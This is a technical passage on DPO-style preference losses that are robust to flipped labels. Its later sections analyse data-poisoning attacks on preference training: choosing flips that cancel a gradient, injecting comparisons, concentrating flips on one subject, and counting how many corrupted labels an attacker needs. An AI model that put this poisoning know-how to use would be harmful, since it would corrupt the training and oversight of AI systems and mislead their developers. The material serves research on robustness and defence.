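Swapping the winner and loser adds the margin $m$ to the DPO loss, so cDPO, which assumes each label is flipped with probability $c$, adds $cm$ to the loss. The gradient weight is therefore $\sigma(-m)-c$, which tends to $1-c$ as the margin becomes very negative. With $c=0.1$, the weight reaches zero at a margin of 2.2 and is negative above it, so cDPO stops the model from becoming more than 90% certain of an isolated label.

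Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in 2024, subtracts the loss for the opposite label instead of adding it. Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, restate the formula, which the same identity simplifies:

$$\frac{(1-c)\,\ell(m)-c\,\ell(-m)}{1-2c}=\ell(m)-\frac{c}{1-2c}\,m$$

rDPO gives a label the weight $\sigma(-m)+\frac{c}{1-2c}$, which approaches $\frac{1-c}{1-2c}$ as $m\to-\infty$. This limit is 1.125 for $c=0.1$ and 3 for $c=0.4$, compared with 1 for DPO, so rDPO gives an extreme label more pull than DPO does.

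*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints the cDPO formula under the name rDPO, although the two methods change DPO in opposite directions.

The purpose of rDPO is to remove the average effect of random flips. If flips really occur at rate $c$, the average of the rDPO loss over the noisy labels equals the DPO loss on the clean ones. In the earlier example, careful annotators prefer a response 90% of the time, and a 10% flip rate lowers its recorded share to 82%. With $c=0.1$, the three losses fit:

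| Loss | Fitted preference | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82% | 1.5 |
| cDPO | 76% | 1.1 |
| rDPO | 90% | 2.2 |

rDPO recovers the clean preference, while cDPO shrinks the gap further than the noise did.

Random flips multiply the average signal by $1-2c$. rDPO divides by the same factor to compensate, which also amplifies the wrong labels. One flip shifts the DPO gradient by $\beta$ times the feature difference. rDPO multiplies this shift by $1/(1-2c)$, and cDPO multiplies it by $1-2c$. For a 90 to 10 tally and $c=0.05$, one flip lowers the fitted gap by 0.11 under DPO, 0.07 under cDPO and 0.19 under rDPO. Raising $c$ as a precaution against an attacker therefore makes each of the attacker's flips more powerful under rDPO.

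rDPO has a further problem when a dataset has only one label per pair. Under DPO, a label's pull fades toward zero as the model fits the label, but under rDPO it never falls below $\frac{c}{1-2c}$. A flexible model can therefore keep lowering the loss indefinitely by widening the gap between the two responses, even if the label is wrong.

Results are mixed on whether the correction is worthwhile. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared models trained on flipped labels with one trained by DPO on clean labels. On average, the model trained by DPO on flipped labels won 40.7% of comparisons against the clean-label model, the rDPO model 45.3% and the cDPO model 36.8%, although both corrections used the true flip rate. In a test by Fujisawa and colleagues with 40% of labels flipped, rDPO did slightly worse than DPO.

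### A flip model that lets extreme labels fade

An assumed flip rate does not have to increase the pull of extreme labels. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, build the flips into the predicted probability instead of correcting the loss afterwards. If the model gives the label a probability of $p=\sigma(m)$ and the flip rate is $\varepsilon$, the chance of seeing that label in the noisy data is $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)$. Their method, FA-DPO, minimises the negative logarithm of this chance. Its weight is

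$$w(m)=\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon}\,(1-p)$$

For any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1/2, this tends to 0 as $p$ does. An extreme label loses its pull because a flipped label explains it better than any change in the model would.

For a single pair with many labels, FA-DPO and rDPO give the same result, and both correct a recorded 82% back to 90%. When comparisons share parameters, as they do in any real model, an outlier with extreme features can move an rDPO fit much further than an FA-DPO fit.

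Xu and colleagues estimate a separate flip probability $\varepsilon$ for each comparison, using a logistic regression on the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the model and their implicit rewards. If the estimate exceeds one half, training reverses the label. This method covers errors that depend on content, such as those made by annotators who tire when reading long answers. However, the estimates and the policy depend on each other, and the proof that the flip model converges assumes that the policy's predictions are already accurate.

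### IPO: unlimited in theory, modest on a single pair

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, write it as

$$f(m)=\big(m-\tfrac12\big)^2,\qquad w(m)=1-2m$$

The weight is 7 at a margin of $-3$ and has no upper limit. Fujisawa and colleagues reach the same conclusion, although they print the loss with a sigmoid around the margin. That sigmoid would make the weight vanish at extreme margins, but the gradient in their appendix omits it and matches the squared loss.

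IPO rarely produces extreme margins, so the unlimited weight it can give a label is less harmful than it sounds. For one pair in which a share $p$ of labels favours A, the best-fitting margin is $p-\tfrac12$. Flipping one label in 100 moves this margin by 0.01 whatever the tally, and a unanimous vote gives a margin of only one half. With two responses, the resulting policy has the same odds as the regularised Nash policy, so a lone dissenter at 99 to 1 has equally little effect on both.

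A single comparison can have high leverage, meaning a large effect on what the model learns, when its two responses differ much more than those in other comparisons. In the formality example, the two responses in each of 100 comparisons differ by one unit of formality, and the more formal response wins 90 times. IPO gives formality a value of 0.40. Adding one comparison in which the more formal response loses, with a difference of 10 units, lowers the value by 56% under IPO and 37% under DPO. If the difference is 30 units, the value falls by 94% under IPO and 82% under DPO.

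### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues set out to make the pull of an extreme label vanish. They start from the observation that DPO maximises the average logarithm of the probabilities $\sigma(m)$ that the model gives to the labels. The logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so a nearly impossible label can dominate the total. Their method, Hölder-DPO, replaces the logarithm with powers, following a statistical measure called the density power divergence:

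$$f(m)=-(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(m)^{\gamma}+\gamma\,\sigma(m)^{1+\gamma}$$

The derivative of $\sigma^{\gamma}$ is $\gamma\sigma^{\gamma}(1-\sigma)$, and that of $\sigma^{1+\gamma}$ is $(1+\gamma)\sigma^{1+\gamma}(1-\sigma)$. Combining the two terms gives the weight

$$w(m)=\gamma(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(m)^{\gamma}\,\sigma(-m)^{2}$$

As $m\to-\infty$, $\sigma(m)^\gamma$ tends to zero, and so does the weight. With the default $\gamma=2$, the weight is largest at a margin of zero, where it is 0.375. It falls to 0.012 at $-3$ and 0.00004 at $-6$. Larger values of $\gamma$ move the peak to positive margins, so with $\gamma=6$ a label has the most weight when the model already agrees with it by a margin of 1.1.

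The choice of $\gamma$ also determines what the loss does with honest disagreement. For one pair with many labels, the fit settles where the two sides balance. The ratio of their weights is

$$\frac{w(m)}{w(-m)}=e^{(\gamma-2)m}$$

With $\gamma=1$, the pulls from the two sets of labels balance at $m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the same margin as in DPO. With $\gamma=2$, a label for A and a label for B pull equally hard at every margin, so the model always moves toward the majority's choice and the margin grows without limit, as it would if the labels were unanimous. The default version of Hölder-DPO is therefore close to a majority rule. With $\gamma$ above 2, which response the model learns to prefer can depend on where training starts. If 90% of labels favour A and $\gamma=6$, a model that begins with a margin of more than 0.55 against A moves further toward B.

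This differs from the theory behind the method, in which the model recovers the true preference probabilities. The theory uses an integral over all possible comparisons, which the implementation replaces with an average over the labels in the dataset. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is coarse.

Hölder-DPO also estimates the contamination rate without any clean data. If $\sigma_i$ is the probability that the trained model gives to label $i$ and $\bar\sigma$ is their average, the estimate is

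$$\hat\varepsilon=1-\bar\sigma\,\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^{\gamma}}{\sum_i\sigma_i^{1+\gamma}}$$

If a model assigns every correct label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0, the fraction equals 1. The average $\bar\sigma$ then equals the share of correct labels, and the estimate is exact.

Real models come close to this only under a tail assumption: when the model is nearly right, the average of $\sigma^\gamma$ over the flipped labels must be almost zero. With $\gamma = 2$, a flipped label on a pair with a true gap of 3 fits this assumption, because its probability is 0.047 and the square is 0.002. On a pair with a gap of 0.2, a flipped label has a probability of 0.45 and a square of 0.20. The method therefore largely fails to detect flips on close pairs and gives them near its maximum weight.

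### How Hölder-DPO performed

Fujisawa and colleagues first trained GPT2-large to write positive film reviews. The model completed the openings of reviews from IMDb, and a sentiment classifier decided which of two completions was more positive. The researchers discarded pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 or less, kept 10,000 for training, and flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels at random. Hölder-DPO earned a higher average reward than DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO at every flip rate, and its reward fell only slightly as the rate rose. Its estimate of the share of flipped labels was accurate up to 20% and too low beyond that.

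At a flip rate of 40%, they also varied $\gamma$. The last column below follows from the two before it and the true flip rate:

| $\gamma$ | Average reward | Estimated flip rate | Flagged labels that were flipped | Flipped labels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

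When $\gamma$ is 2 or more, raising it flags more of the flipped labels but also more of the correct ones. The best value depends on the true flip rate, which a developer normally doesn't know. Nearly all the labels flagged at the default value are wrong, but the default misses almost half of the wrong labels.

The second experiment used Golden HH, a cleaned dataset of 42,500 training conversations in which GPT-4 wrote many of the preferred answers. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, compared each trained model's answers with the preferred ones. Hölder-DPO had the highest win rate with both base models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2. With Phi-2, it was the only method to win more than half the time.

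In the third, the researchers flipped 40% of the labels in OASST1, a collection of conversations in 35 languages, and trained two larger models:

| Loss | Win rate, Ministral-8B | Win rate, NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

All three experiments flipped labels at random. In the IMDb test, a single classifier also produced every correct label, so each dissenting label was an error by construction and there were few close calls. These conditions favour a loss that follows the majority, and may explain why $\gamma=1$, which preserves the size of disagreements, did worst.

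### Earlier losses also redescend

Fujisawa and colleagues claim that no earlier alignment loss redescends. The claim holds for DPO, cDPO, rDPO and IPO, but it appears to be wrong for Dr. DPO, which *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced. As Fujisawa and colleagues state it, the Dr. DPO loss over $N$ comparisons is

$$-\beta'\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i}\sigma(m_i)^{1/\beta'}\Big)$$

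where $\beta'$ is a positive setting separate from $\beta$. Differentiating gives comparison $i$ the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\sigma(m_i)^{1/\beta'}}{\frac1N\sum_j\sigma(m_j)^{1/\beta'}}\;\sigma(-m_i)$$

If one label becomes extreme, its numerator goes to zero while the other comparisons keep the denominator positive, so its weight vanishes. How quickly this happens depends on $\beta'$. When $\beta'$ is large, the weight stays close to DPO's until the margin is very negative.

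The appendix to the Hölder-DPO paper derives a limit above zero because the denominator changes between the gradient and the influence function. In the gradient, the denominator averages over the whole contaminated dataset, as the loss requires, but in the influence function it averages over only the flipped comparisons. When these all become implausible together, the numerator and denominator shrink at the same rate, so their ratio stays near 1. With the honest comparisons back in the denominator, the limit is zero.

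Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO are closely related. Minimising the Dr. DPO loss means maximising the average of $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$, which the first term of Hölder-DPO also rewards when $\gamma=1/\beta'$. So the redescending property can't by itself explain why Hölder-DPO beat Dr. DPO by almost three percentage points on OASST1.

Some symmetric losses also redescend. A loss is symmetric if $f(m)+f(-m)$ is the same for every margin $m$. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such losses in a method called SymPO. One example is the sigmoid loss, $f(m)=\sigma(-m)$, whose weight $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$ approaches zero at both extremes of the margin. Another is the unhinged loss, which does not redescend because it is a straight line, so every label pulls equally hard at every margin.

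With $\beta'=1$, Dr. DPO has the same minimum as the sigmoid loss. Hölder-DPO is also symmetric at its default setting, $\gamma=2$. The loss is then $-3\sigma^2+2\sigma^3$, and its values at $m$ and $-m$ always sum to $-1$.

The table compares the weights, with $c=\varepsilon=0.1$, $\beta'=1$ and $\gamma=2$. It includes SLiC, which uses the hinge loss $\max(0,1-m)$. Multiplying a loss by a constant scales all its weights equally, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

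| Loss | $m=3$ | $m=0$ | $m=-3$ | Limit as $m\to-\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1 |
| cDPO | −0.05 | 0.40 | 0.85 | $1-c=0.9$ |
| rDPO | 0.17 | 0.63 | 1.08 | $\frac{1-c}{1-2c}=1.125$ |
| IPO | −5 | 1 | 7 | unlimited |
| SLiC | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unhinged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FA-DPO | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Sigmoid, Dr. DPO (up to a common factor) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
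| Hölder-DPO | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0 |

Nishimori and colleagues describe ROPO, another method from 2024, as combining a sigmoid-based term with rejection sampling and the filtering of noisy comparisons, so its robustness doesn't come from the loss alone.

### Capping and token weights

Developers can also winsorize DPO by replacing values beyond a limit with the limit itself. The result depends on which value they cap. If they cap each comparison's loss at 3, its gradient becomes zero once the margin falls below about $-2.9$, so the loss redescends and the label abruptly loses all its pull. If they cap the weight at 0.8, they only lower DPO's limit on a label's pull, and an extreme label keeps a pull of 0.8 however implausible it becomes.

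Evidence that caps help comes from training on ordinary labelled examples. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) tested capped updates in a method that estimates gradients from changes in the loss. With 30% of labels corrupted, accuracy was 73.7% with the cap and 68.1% without it, but the advantage disappeared when half the labels were corrupted. The paper attributes the gain to the cap reducing the weight of hard-to-fit examples, which include ambiguous examples as well as mislabelled ones.

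*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) gives weights to individual tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a response. In the paper's example, one answer correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital and the other names Sydney, "as it is the largest city". Most of the words in the second answer are harmless, but DPO treats the whole answer as better or worse.

Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound on how far noisy labels bias the gradient. The weights that minimise their objective shrink exponentially with the flip probability times the size of the token's gradient. Neither the flip probability nor the gradient is cheap to obtain, so PORT uses a substitute. It ranks the probabilities of all tokens in a batch and compares the percentile of the rejected response's token at position $t$ with that of the chosen response's token at the same position. If the gap between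 them is $\Delta_t$, the token weight is

$$w_t=a\,e^{\rho\Delta_t}$$

where $a$ and $\rho$ are settings. A gap between percentiles can't exceed 1 in size, so the weight is never below $a\,e^{-|\rho|}$. With the DPO loss, PORT thus reduces the pull of an extreme label without cancelling it. The pairing of tokens is also crude, because the tenth token of one response may have nothing to do with the tenth token of the other. Zhu and colleagues report consistent gains over methods that weight whole responses, on Anthropic's HH data and the AlpacaFarm benchmark.

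*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* instead learns a weight for each preference label and gives the rest of the weight to the reversed label. Its models beat models trained with DPO on clean labels in 53.4% to 55.1% of comparisons as the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%. The clean labels had no injected flips, so undoing flips can't explain the whole advantage.

### Training can settle in the wrong place

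The DPO loss of a log-linear policy is convex, so it has no local minima that aren't global. A loss whose weight vanishes at extreme margins can't be convex unless it is constant, because the weight of a convex loss never falls as the margin becomes more negative. With such a loss, the final fit may therefore depend on the starting point.

In DPO-style training, the policy usually starts as a copy of the reference model, so every margin is zero. At that point, all the losses above except FA-DPO, which has separate flip rates, give every comparison the same weight. The model has to learn something from the data before its margins can identify a suspect label, and the bad labels affect that early learning.

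In the formality example, the 90 wins and 10 losses give a net upward pull of 80 units at the start. An added comparison in which the formal response loses by 30 units of formality pulls downward with a strength of 30. Under Hölder-DPO with $\gamma=2$, the value of formality still rises, the added comparison soon becomes implausible, and its pull fades. DPO settles at 0.41 with this outlier, far below the 2.20 it fits without it.

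If the added comparison differs by 100 units, its pull on the first step is 100, against 80 in the opposite direction. The value falls slightly below zero and stops at about $-0.007$, where the two pulls balance. A large positive value would give a much lower total loss, but gradient descent with small steps never reaches it. Loh's remedy of starting from the solution of a convex loss doesn't help here, because the same outlier has already pulled the DPO fit to $-0.004$. Redescending losses therefore need a separate limit on leverage, such as normalised features.

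These losses can also suppress correct labels when the starting model is already confident and wrong. At a margin of $-6$, a correct label pulls about 27,000 times as hard under DPO as under Hölder-DPO with $\gamma=2$. If a developer continues training a poisoned model and keeps the old reference, correct labels could have little effect.

Concentrated flips exploit the same weakness. An attacker who flips 31 of 100 labels on one subject turns an 80 to 20 split into 49 to 51. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, DPO still produces the response the honest majority preferred 40% of the time. A symmetric loss pushes the policy toward the false majority until training stops, and if the loss also redescends, the 49 labels still favoring that response gradually lose their influence.

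### Minority views look like errors

A loss that depends on margins doesn't account for why a label disagrees with the model. The annotator may have clicked the wrong button, may belong to a minority with different values, or may have noticed a mistake that most people missed.

Suppose 95 annotators prefer a fluent medical answer and five doctors prefer a plainer one because the fluent answer recommends a dangerous dose. At the best fit under DPO, each doctor's label pulls 19 times as hard as each annotator's, so the two groups balance at a reward gap of 2.9. Under Hölder-DPO with $\gamma=2$, all the labels pull equally hard, so the majority keeps widening the gap.

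The contamination estimate also counts disagreement as error. Suppose a dataset has no errors, but people split 80 to 20 on every pair. A model that follows the majority completely gives 80% of labels a probability of 1 and the rest a probability of 0, and the estimate is 20% contamination. Even a model that fits the 80 to 20 split exactly yields an estimate of 14% when $\gamma=2$. An estimate from real data, such as those Fujisawa and colleagues published, therefore measures how many labels the model gives a low probability, and only some of those are errors.

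Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in an appendix. Their definition of robustness treats the majority view as the target and disagreement with it as noise. They consider this reasonable for removing toxic text or following instructions, but potentially harmful for matters of opinion, where they recommend methods that protect under-represented groups. FA-DPO carries a further risk because the model learns the opposite of what the annotator said when the estimated flip rate is above one half.

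Of the losses in the table, cDPO avoids some of this damage. It reduces confidence in every label, whether or not the label is surprising, so a minority keeps most of its influence. But cDPO also understates preferences that are strong and correct, which may be why it did worse than plain DPO in the 2026 comparison.

### Most guarantees cover random flips

The guarantee for rDPO requires every label to have the same chance of being flipped and the developer to know that chance. Symmetric losses remove the need to know it. If flips occur at rate $\varepsilon$, the average loss on a noisy label is

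$$(1-\varepsilon)f(m)+\varepsilon f(-m)=(1-2\varepsilon)f(m)+\varepsilon K$$

With a symmetric loss, random flips rescale the loss and add a constant, neither of which changes where its minimum lies. Nishimori and colleagues add that a policy trained with a reward model improves on the reference model if the reward model ranks every response correctly, even if the sizes of the rewards are wrong. They prove that symmetric losses produce such a ranking when the data cover all pairs of responses.

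They also argue that the result extends to one-sided errors, such as those of an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over an older model's regardless of quality. The argument works for a bias toward the response shown first, if the order is random, but a bias toward one model is different because it depends on the content. Suppose GPT-4's response is truly better in 40% of pairs and annotators label all of those correctly, but mislabel 45% of the rest in its favour. GPT-4 then wins 67% of the labels. Under a symmetric loss, a reward model that learns one overall preference between the two sources will prefer GPT-4, although with clean labels it would have preferred the older model.

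A special loss may not be necessary when labels are flipped purely at random. Im and Li study DPO, IPO and SLiC after a limited number of training steps, in a simplified setting where the prompts form two clusters and each response is a single token. If the clusters are well separated and the dataset is large, the error on new comparisons stays near zero for flip rates up to just below one half. Keeping the error this low takes far more data when the clusters overlap.

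PORT's guarantee of a smaller gradient bias allows the flip probability to vary between comparisons, but it applies only when the reweighting is slight and the noise meets a condition. For labels that become less reliable as two responses get closer in quality, the condition is that annotators are less certain than the model.

The influence result for Hölder-DPO doesn't require flips to be random, so it also covers a label an attacker chose. However, it applies to a vanishingly small amount of contamination around a model that has already learned the clean preferences. For larger amounts, Fujisawa and colleagues rely on the tail assumption, which an attacker can violate by flipping close pairs. Yang and colleagues prove a bound for chosen flips, but they get it by deleting comparisons before training and using the ordinary DPO loss on the rest.

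## How many corrupted comparisons an attacker needs in theory

One flipped label moves a model only slightly, so an attacker needs many to produce a particular behaviour. The number depends on whether the attacker flips existing labels or injects new comparisons, and on how much of the honest data counts against the change. For developers, other results give an upper bound on how much reward a policy can lose when a given share of the data is corrupt.

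### Flips that add up to a target

Suppose an attacker wants DPO to finish at particular parameters $\theta^\dagger$. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* shows how to choose which labels to flip when the policy is log-linear. The paper's DPO loss is a sum over all comparisons plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ for moving away from the reference model's parameters. The penalty makes the loss strongly convex, meaning its curvature stays above a fixed positive level in every direction, so training has a single endpoint, where the gradient is zero.

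At the target, the honest data and the penalty together have a gradient $g^\dagger$, which would push the model away. Flipping comparison $i$ shifts the gradient by the fixed vector $\beta v_i$, where $v_i$ is the winner's features minus the loser's. The attacker therefore needs a set $F$ of comparisons whose shifts cancel $g^\dagger$:

$$\sum_{i\in F}\beta v_i=-g^\dagger$$

No difference $v_i$ is longer than 2 in this analysis, so $K$ flips can shift the gradient by at most $2\beta K$. This gives a lower bound on the number of flips:

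$$K\ \ge\ \frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}$$

An attacker who accepts a leftover gradient of length $t$ needs at least $(\|g^\dagger\|-t)/(2\beta)$.

In the 100 comparisons that differ by one unit of formality, the formal response wins 90. If we ignore the penalty, an attacker who wants a policy that is indifferent to formality must cancel the gradient of length $40\beta$ that the honest labels leave at that target. The lower bound is 20 flips, but the attacker needs 40 because each difference here has a length of 1 instead of the maximum of 2. Those 40 flips make the tally 50 to 50. To reverse the preference to 10 against 90, the attacker must cancel a gradient of length $80\beta$. The bound is then 40 flips, but the attacker needs 80.

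With 1,000 comparisons at the same rates, all these numbers are ten times as large. A small $\beta$ does not protect the model in this example, because $g^\dagger$ is proportional to $\beta$, which cancels the $\beta$ in the denominator.

The limit on feature length matters more. In the paper's test on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with $\beta=1$, a single flip shifts the gradient by up to 3.47, which is more than $2\beta$. Dividing by $2\beta$ would therefore overstate the minimum number of flips by up to 74%, so a developer should divide by the largest shift in the actual data.

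### Why the exact problem is hard

An attack may be impossible even if the attacker can flip as many labels as the lower bound requires. Suppose the attacker wants to change the value of a feature by 1, but both responses in every comparison have the same amount of that feature. With $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the penalty contributes a gradient of 1, and the lower bound is five flips. But no number of flips would work, because flipping these labels doesn't change the gradient in that feature's direction.

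Even when a suitable set exists, finding it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper states this without a proof, but the reason is visible when there is only one feature. Each flip then contributes a single number, and the attacker must find numbers that add up to a given total, which is a classic hard problem called subset-sum. If the available shifts are 0.3, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.6 and the total is 1.8, taking the largest first leaves 0.2, which none of the other shifts can make up. The only solution is 0.7 and 1.1. With 100 comparisons there are about $10^{30}$ possible sets.

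This hardness gives developers little protection. It concerns the worst case, and both of the paper's approximate search methods found all seven flips behind a target the researchers had built from 50 real comparisons, the faster one in about 0.14 milliseconds. An attacker who only wants to push the model as far as possible in one direction has the easier task of ranking the flips by how far each shifts the gradient that way and taking the top $K$.

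### What the certificates rule out

The simple bound assumes that all the shifts could point the same way. If they point in different directions, they partly cancel and the attacker needs more of them. Let $B$ be the length of the largest shift, and let $\mu$ be the coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two shifts. Expanding the squared length of a sum of $K$ shifts gives $K$ squared lengths and $K(K-1)$ cross terms, so the squared length is at most $B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big)$. No attack with $K$ flips can succeed if

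$$\big(\|g^\dagger\|-t\big)^2>B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big)$$

A second certificate replaces the right-hand side with $K\|V\|^2$, where $\|V\|$ is the spectral norm of the matrix whose columns are the shifts. This norm measures how strongly the shifts can reinforce one another across the whole dataset.

The table applies the coherence certificate to a target whose gradient is 20 times as long as the largest shift, with $t=0$. The two middle values of $\mu$ come from sets of 401 comparisons in the paper's experiments.

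| Shifts | Coherence $\mu$ | Fewest flips not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Two of them parallel | 1 | 20 |
| Random selection of real comparisons | 0.807 | 23 |
| Real comparisons chosen to differ | 0.263 | 38 |
| All at right angles | 0 | 400 |

Coherence depends on the most similar pair of comparisons, so two near-duplicates are enough to reduce the certificate to the simple bound. Large preference datasets are likely to contain such pairs.

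A certificate of "no attack with $K$ flips" also applies to only one target, and a developer doesn't know which target an attacker has in mind. It counts an attack as successful if the leftover gradient at that target is at most $t$. Strong convexity guarantees that such an attack puts the trained parameters no farther from the target than $t$ divided by the minimum curvature. But a leftover gradient above $t$ only guarantees a distance greater than $t$ divided by the maximum curvature, and a policy that far from the target may still do what the attacker wanted.

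### Injected comparisons

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, analyse injection by an attacker who knows the training setup and can write a pair of responses with any desired feature difference. For a reward model with target weights $\omega^\dagger$ and $n$ honest comparisons of single responses, they prove that the attacker needs no more than about

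$$\frac{\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2+2n\|\omega^\dagger\|}{0.2785}$$

injected comparisons. When $\|\omega^\dagger\|=1$ and the penalty is small, this is about seven times the honest dataset.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites this work as showing that the number of injections must grow linearly with the dataset. An upper bound shows only that a linear number is enough, but for some targets a short calculation confirms that it is also necessary. If the target model gives an injected label a margin of $x$, that comparison cancels $x/(1+e^x)$ of $\omega^\dagger\cdot g^\dagger$, the dot product of the target weights and the honest gradient. A larger difference between the responses gives the comparison more influence, but it also makes the target model more certain of the label, which reduces that influence. The amount cancelled is largest at $x=1.28$, where it is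 0.2785.

In the formality example, reversing the 90-to-10 preference means changing the value of formality from 2.197 to $-2.197$. The honest gradient at that target is $-80$, and multiplying it by the target value gives 175.8, so the attacker needs at least 632 injections, compared with 80 flips. If every injected pair differed by one full unit of formality, the attacker would need 800. The general formula, which holds for any honest data, gives 1,578. With ten times as much honest data, the minimum of 632 rises to about 6,300.

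The number of corrupted comparisons needed does not always grow linearly with the size of the honest dataset. If features are unbounded, a single extreme outlier can erase the preference for formality, as the logistic-regression results showed. Growth also stops when the honest data contain no information about the target. Suppose the attacker wants to give a value of 3 to a feature that never varies in the honest comparisons, such as the presence of a rare phrase. Only the penalty counteracts the attack, so with $\lambda=1$, 33 well-chosen injections are enough, whether the honest dataset has 100 comparisons or a million.

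### Is DPO harder to poison than a reward model?

For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Leaving out rounding and the attacker's tolerance, the attacker needs at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{0.2785}\,\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2-n$$

injections. This number falls as the honest dataset grows. With $\lambda=1$ and 50,000 honest comparisons, it is positive only if the target lies more than 118 units from the reference model. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can become empty, but consider it reasonable to assume that targets are far away or datasets small.

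They divide this lower bound by the upper bound for reward models and conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible, relative to RLHF, as the target moves away from the reference. This advantage comes from the penalty. With log-linear policies and the same features, the reward weights that produce a given policy are $\beta$ times the difference between its parameters and the reference parameters. The same $\lambda$ therefore penalises the DPO parameters $1/\beta^2$ times as heavily as the reward weights, or 100 times when $\beta=0.1$. When there is no honest data, the two bounds differ only by that factor. Standard DPO has no such penalty. If both methods drop it and RLHF finds its best policy exactly, they fit the same reward differences, so the same poisoned data give the same policy.

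### How much reward corruption can cost

A developer may care more about how bad the trained policy can get than about a particular target. The usual measure of a policy's shortfall is the suboptimality gap, the difference in average true reward between a good comparison policy and the trained one.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, let an attacker inspect the dataset and then set a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels, leaving the responses unchanged. Their strongest result assumes uniform coverage, meaning that the honest feature differences vary by at least $\xi>0$ in every direction. For a reward model followed by the best policy under it, they prove, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

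$$\text{gap}\ \le\ \frac{C}{\gamma\,\xi}\left(\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),\qquad \frac1\gamma=2+e^{B}+e^{-B}$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $B$ now stands for the limit on the length of the reward weights. The second term in the brackets is chance error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The first term does not shrink with more data if the attacker corrupts the same share of the comparisons.

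This theorem uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, with no trimming or redescending weights. Because the features are bounded, the curvature is at least $\gamma\xi$, so no label has an influence greater than $1/(\gamma\xi)$. The corruption term is that limit multiplied by $\varepsilon$ and a constant. Unlike the influence function, the theorem holds for any $\varepsilon$ below one half.

The limit can be very large. $1/\gamma$ is 5 when $B=1$, 22 when $B=3$ and 405 when $B=6$. Because the feature differences have a length of at most 1, $\xi$ is at most 1 divided by the number of features. With 1,000 features, $B=1$ and 0.1% of labels corrupted, the corruption term is at least $5.1\,C$. The proof's constant $C$ is greater than 1, so this term exceeds 2, the most that any two policies can differ in average reward, and the theorem gives no useful limit in that case.

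Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let the attacker alter features as well as labels. They call this Huber contamination, but the model is closer to a replacement budget because the attacker sees the data before choosing what to change. Their method fits the reward model to the $1-\varepsilon$ share of comparisons that it explains best. Under uniform coverage, the gap is nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$. Zhou and colleagues found that an earlier version of the proof had mistakenly omitted the factor $1/\gamma$. The theorem in the July 2026 revision includes an exponential factor.

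### Incomplete coverage and concentrated corruption

Uniform coverage is a strong assumption, because real datasets contain little information about many features. A weaker assumption requires the data to vary enough only in the directions where a good policy differs from a reference policy. Both groups then use pessimism, which means they collect all the reward weights that fit the data nearly as well as the best ones and choose the policy whose worst-case reward over that set is highest.

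With this weaker coverage, Zhou and colleagues' bound grows with $\sqrt\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$. Mandal and colleagues' bound grows with $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, because their algorithm has to work out slopes from estimates of a policy's value. A version that obtains the slopes directly reaches $\sqrt\varepsilon$, under a different coverage condition. To halve the bound, a developer would have to cut corruption to a half of its original level if the bound grows with $\varepsilon$, a quarter if it grows with $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and a sixteenth if it grows with $\varepsilon^{1/4}$.

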